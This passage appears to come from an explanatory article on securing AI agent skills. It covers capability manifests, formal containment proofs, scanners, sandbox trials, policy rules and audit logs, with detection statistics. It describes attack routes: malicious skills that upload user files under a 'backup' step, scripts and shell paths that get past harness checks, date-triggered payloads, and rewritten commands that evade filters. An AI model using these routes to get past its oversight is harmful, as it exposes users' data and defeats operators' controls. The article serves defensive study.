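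The levels exist because people who have to approve everything soon stop checking what they approve. The proposal is inconsistent about actions that a skill didn't declare. In one passage, the harness refuses them outright, while in another it refers them to the company's policy or to a person. Refusal seems better for an agent that works unattended, since nobody is there to ask.

Bhardwaj adds a rule that a skill called by another skill gets no more capabilities than its caller has. A formatter without network access therefore can't get it by calling a skill that has it. SkillFortify currently checks capabilities only by analysing a skill before installation. Bhardwaj has designed run-time enforcement but hasn't built it.

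Enforcement has to cover every route to the same resource. Xia and colleagues tested the documented controls of two agent systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and found a way to reach files through the shell that the rules for file tools didn't cover. Scripts can also bypass a harness that checks only the model's requests. The harness would allow a request to run format.py, which the manifest permits, without detecting that a malicious parse-lib inside the script is uploading files. Stopping the upload requires a sandbox that applies the same limits to the script's own process.

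With such a sandbox, the formatter could do little harm outside the project folder. It could still ruin the generated database script, because it has permission to format files in that folder. Capability limits therefore reduce the damage from a misreading but don't make one less likely.

### What the containment proofs cover

The FORMAL level was only an aspiration when *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* appeared in May 2026. Its author followed it the same month with a plan for reaching that level, Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*. If D is the set of capabilities a skill declares and C(τ) is the set that appears in a run τ, the proof has to establish

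```
C(τ) ⊆ D    for every run τ that the harness admits
```

Metere makes no attempt to predict the model, and assumes that it might request anything. The proof has three parts:

1. An analyser reads each script and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. If a script builds new code as it runs, the analyser has to assume it could do anything, so the script fails.
2. A type checker proves that the part of the harness that carries out the model's requests accepts only declared capabilities.
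3. A solver searches all sequences of requests up to some length for one that changes something without leaving a matching entry in the log.

The author ships the check results with the skill, and the user's harness repeats the checks, so the user doesn't have to trust the author's word. In Metere's worked example, the declaration for a skill that summarises web pages listed contacting one site and reading from a cache folder. The analyser found that the skill's script also wrote to that folder. The operator could then declare the extra capability or change the script.

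The proof assumes that the harness works correctly, that no request can get around it, and that the analyser accounts for everything the scripting language can do. Metere lists three risks that the proof doesn't cover even if these assumptions hold. The model could reveal a secret in an ordinary message to the user, which requires no capability. Someone else could change a file after an action is approved but before it runs. Someone could also trick or pressure a person into approving something they should refuse.

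The released code provides a weaker guarantee than the theory describes. It finds risky operations in scripts by matching text patterns, which can miss an operation written in an unanticipated form, so it doesn't establish the guarantee that the first part needs. It also tries every sequence in turn instead of using a solver. With |D| declared capabilities and sequences of length K, there are (|D| + 1)^K sequences. Ten capabilities and eight requests give about 200 million, which is feasible to check. The worked example uses 100 requests, and with three capabilities that would give 4^100, or about 10^60, which is too many for any computer to try. For longer sequences, the user has to rely on the harness detecting a mismatch during the session.

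Metere also claims that a model under an attacker's control can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per request, where |D| is the number of capabilities the skill has. For a skill with three capabilities, the limit is two bits. This bound counts only the choice of capability. If one of the three is uploading to a permitted site, a single request can carry a whole file.

Metere's companies develop Enclawed, the software that implements both proposals, so he stands to benefit if companies want such proofs. The proofs could be worthwhile for a skill that makes payments. But the formatter would satisfy a perfect containment proof even in the run where it ruined the database script.

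### Translating instructions into a program

Analysers for ordinary code can't do much with a page of English. The scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* therefore has a language model translate SKILL.md into simple statements that resemble Python. The model may use only a fixed list of functions, such as `read_file`, `run_script` and `http_post`. A translation of the formatter skill might look like this:

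```
files = user_input("Which files?")
run_script("scripts/format.py", files)
text  = read_file("references/exceptions.md")
```

A conventional parser then rejects any statement that uses an unknown function, the wrong arguments or a variable that doesn't exist yet, and the model has to try again. The scanner also repairs broken links between steps. If one step reads a file and a later step refers to "the file", for example, the later statement should use the variable that holds the contents.

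Next, the scanner joins these statements to a similar analysis of the skill's scripts. It labels each value by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it, and follows the labels from one statement to the next. It uses fixed rules to find dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a function that sends it over the network. The researchers found a presentation-editing skill whose instructions required a routine-looking "backup" step, but the script behind that step uploaded the user's file to a stranger's server. Joining the two analyses shows the whole path from the instruction to the upload.

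The translation's omissions matter more for the shared-reading condition. The translated example probably omits "Skip files that look machine-generated", because none of the functions represents making a judgement and the scanner deliberately produces nothing for steps without a security-relevant operation. The statements also have no "if", so the agent appears to read exceptions.md every time rather than only when it is unsure. This simplification is reasonable when looking for theft, which matters even if it happens only sometimes. But it removes the parts of the skill that the colleague and the agent disagreed about.

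To measure translation quality, the researchers took one step from each of 400 ClawHub skills and had two people specify what a correct version must contain. Five models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps entirely correctly. If each step has an independent 94% chance of being right, a 20-step skill would be translated without error only about 29% of the time (0.94^20). Many of those errors would make no difference to the verdict, but the sample came from ordinary skills, and an attacker might write steps that are harder to translate.

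The scanner caught an average of 95.2% of 117 malicious skills across the five models. Its precision was 80.2%, so about a fifth of its warnings were wrong, in a test where half the skills were malicious. It wrongly flagged roughly 24% of the benign skills. A reviewer can compare a warning with the translated statements to see where the translation went wrong, which is harder with a model that only gives a verdict.

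### Running the skill before approving it

Another way to find out what an agent does with a skill is to let it try in a sandbox. The Runtime Skill Audit, the system from Lan and Xiao, designs its trials for each skill:

1. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools and data through which it could do harm.
2. The system writes realistic requests that should exercise those parts, and prepares the files, accounts and fake credentials that the requests need.
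3. An agent with only that skill installed carries out the requests, while the system records its actions.
4. An evaluator decides from the record whether the skill is harmful.

For the formatter, the system might put a fake password file in the project folder, ask the agent to tidy the folder and check whether the file's contents are sent anywhere. If the agent recognises a harmful instruction and refuses, the skill still counts as malicious, which makes sense because another model might obey. If a run fails early, the system tries to repair the set-up and run it again, so that a crash doesn't count as good behaviour. When a skill needs an outside service such as Gmail, a dummy version records what the agent tried to do.

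The audit caught 44 of 50 malicious skills (88%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 benign ones (8%). A scanner that used a language model to judge the text caught 49 of the malicious skills but also flagged 45 of the benign ones. With only 50 skills in each group, the audit's true detection rate could be from about 76% to 94%, and its false-alarm rate from about 3% to 19%. Lan and Xiao also tested 20 malicious skills that an automated attacker kept rewriting to avoid detection. Their system caught at least 19 in every round, while scanners that only read the files mostly failed.

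SkillDetonate, another system of this kind, tracks where sensitive data goes in the sandbox. It reportedly detected 97% of synthetic attacks but 87% of real malicious skills, with about 2% false positives. The lower detection rate on real skills is a reason for caution about the Runtime Skill Audit, because its malicious examples came from research benchmarks rather than registries.

The two systems were tested on different skills, so their detection rates don't show which is better at catching attacks. Their false-alarm rates would matter a great deal in a large registry. If 1% of a million skills were malicious, SkillDetonate would raise about 8,700 correct warnings and 19,800 false ones, so roughly three in ten warnings would be right. The Runtime Skill Audit would raise 8,800 correct warnings and 79,200 false ones, so one in ten would be right.

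### How much a clean trial shows

Both systems look for malice, but the colleague also wants to know how often the agent will make an honest mistake. Suppose the agent formats a file it should have skipped with probability p in each run. As with the unwanted actions discussed earlier, N clean runs exclude, at 95% confidence, only values of p above 1 − 0.05^(1/N):

| Clean runs | Failure rates they exclude |
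|---|---|
| 10 | Above 25.9% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

After ten clean runs, the formatter could still be making a mistake in every fourth run. To exclude rates above 5%, the colleague needs 59 runs if the mistake never happens during testing, or 93 if it happens once. Even 5% is a lenient standard, since it would allow ten damaged files a day in a company whose employees use the formatter 200 times a day.

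The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the formatter 59 times on the same JavaScript file shows how it handles that file, but little about how it handles database scripts. Suppose one in ten of the company's files always causes the mistake. The chance of missing the problem is about 0.2% (0.9^59) if the colleague tests 59 files picked at random, but 90% if they pick one file at random and test it 59 times.

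Mixed designs fall in between. Suppose the colleague tries six files ten times each, and results for the same file have a correlation of 0.5. A standard approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, so the 60 runs count as about 11 independent ones, and failure rates up to about 24% remain possible.

Runs can be related in less obvious ways too. They may share a model version that the vendor replaces next week, or an agent may remember something from one trial in the next. A malicious skill may activate only on a certain date, so every trial before then will be clean. Targeted trials like Lan and Xiao's are better at finding such conditions, but the formula doesn't apply to them, because requests designed to provoke harm aren't a random sample of what users ask. Lan and Xiao also say their search isn't exhaustive.

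### Checking each action against the company's rules

The commands that an agent composes on Friday don't exist when the colleague reviews the skill on Monday, but the harness can check each one just before it runs. The company writes its rules in a file that the model can't reach:

```
allow  write  to files in project/
ask    write  to files in project/db/
deny   contact with any host except pypi.org
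```

If the most specific rule applies, the second rule would have protected the database script, because the agent would have asked before formatting it and whoever maintains the database would have said no. Nobody would have had to decide whether the script looks machine-generated. The person who wrote the rule only had to know that files in that folder are delicate, which the skill's author had no way of knowing.

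Programs such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar already evaluate rules like these for ordinary online services. The clearest evidence that they are useful for agents comes from Taneja and Weber's test, in which a product of this kind stopped restricted actions with 23 of 53 skills that registry scanners had cleared. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reports a larger test, with 9,724 requests written by ten families of language models, about half of them meant to be harmful. Enclawed blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones. With an additional monitor for unusual behaviour, it blocked 80.2% of the harmful requests and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere explains that many of the requests it let through were not really harmful, for instance because the model had refused to write an attack. That is plausible, but the true detection rate then depends on how he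 defines an attack.

A check on single actions can confirm that the agent is writing to a permitted file, but usually not that the new contents are correct. It may miss a familiar command in an unfamiliar form, as Pheo's product did with about half of the rewritten commands in Taneja and Weber's tests. Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. An agent allowed to read customer records and post to the company's public website could read the records and then post them, and no rule about either action alone would prevent it. A rule could forbid posting after the agent has read customer records, but the harness would then have to track what the agent had read.

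### Records of what ran

When something goes wrong, the company needs to know which skill was involved. A list of installed skills doesn't show this, because the agent may have used only two of the 50 available. Xia and colleagues recommend records that link the exact version of each skill used to the permissions that applied and the actions that followed. In their comparison of eight agent systems, controls on supplying, selecting and limiting skills were broadly in place. Of the 15 functions they rated as partial or couldn't establish, 14 concerned evidence about runs and its use in improving skills.

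In Metere's design, each log entry includes the digest of the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. At intervals, the harness also compares the log with the files. Every file change must have an approved action in the log, and every approved action must have a matching file change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison detected every deliberately introduced fault and raised no false alarms. However, the faults were all of the four kinds that the comparison catches by definition, which makes the result less impressive. The comparison matches only the type of action and its target, so it wouldn't detect the agent writing the wrong text to the right file.

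Cause is also hard to establish from records. If a log shows that the agent opened SKILL.md and then deleted a folder, either the skill or the user's request may have led to the deletion. Xia and colleagues make the same point about Anthropic's PDF skill, where the record of Claude opening the skill's files shows that it loaded the instructions but doesn't show that it followed them.

For the formatter, an entry from Friday might look like this (with invented digests):

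```
skill       format-code, version 4, digest 3f9a…
files read  SKILL.md
action      run scripts/format.py on db/update_07.sql
decision    allowed, rule 1
result      file changed, c41d… to 08be…
```

The colleague can see from this that the agent had the approved text and never opened exceptions.md. It apparently wasn't unsure about the file, so a better list of exceptions would not have helped. The colleague could instead add a sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent never to format anything in the db folder, or ask for a rule that protects the folder whatever skill is in use. Adding the sentence would create version 5, which would need its own review and another set of trials.
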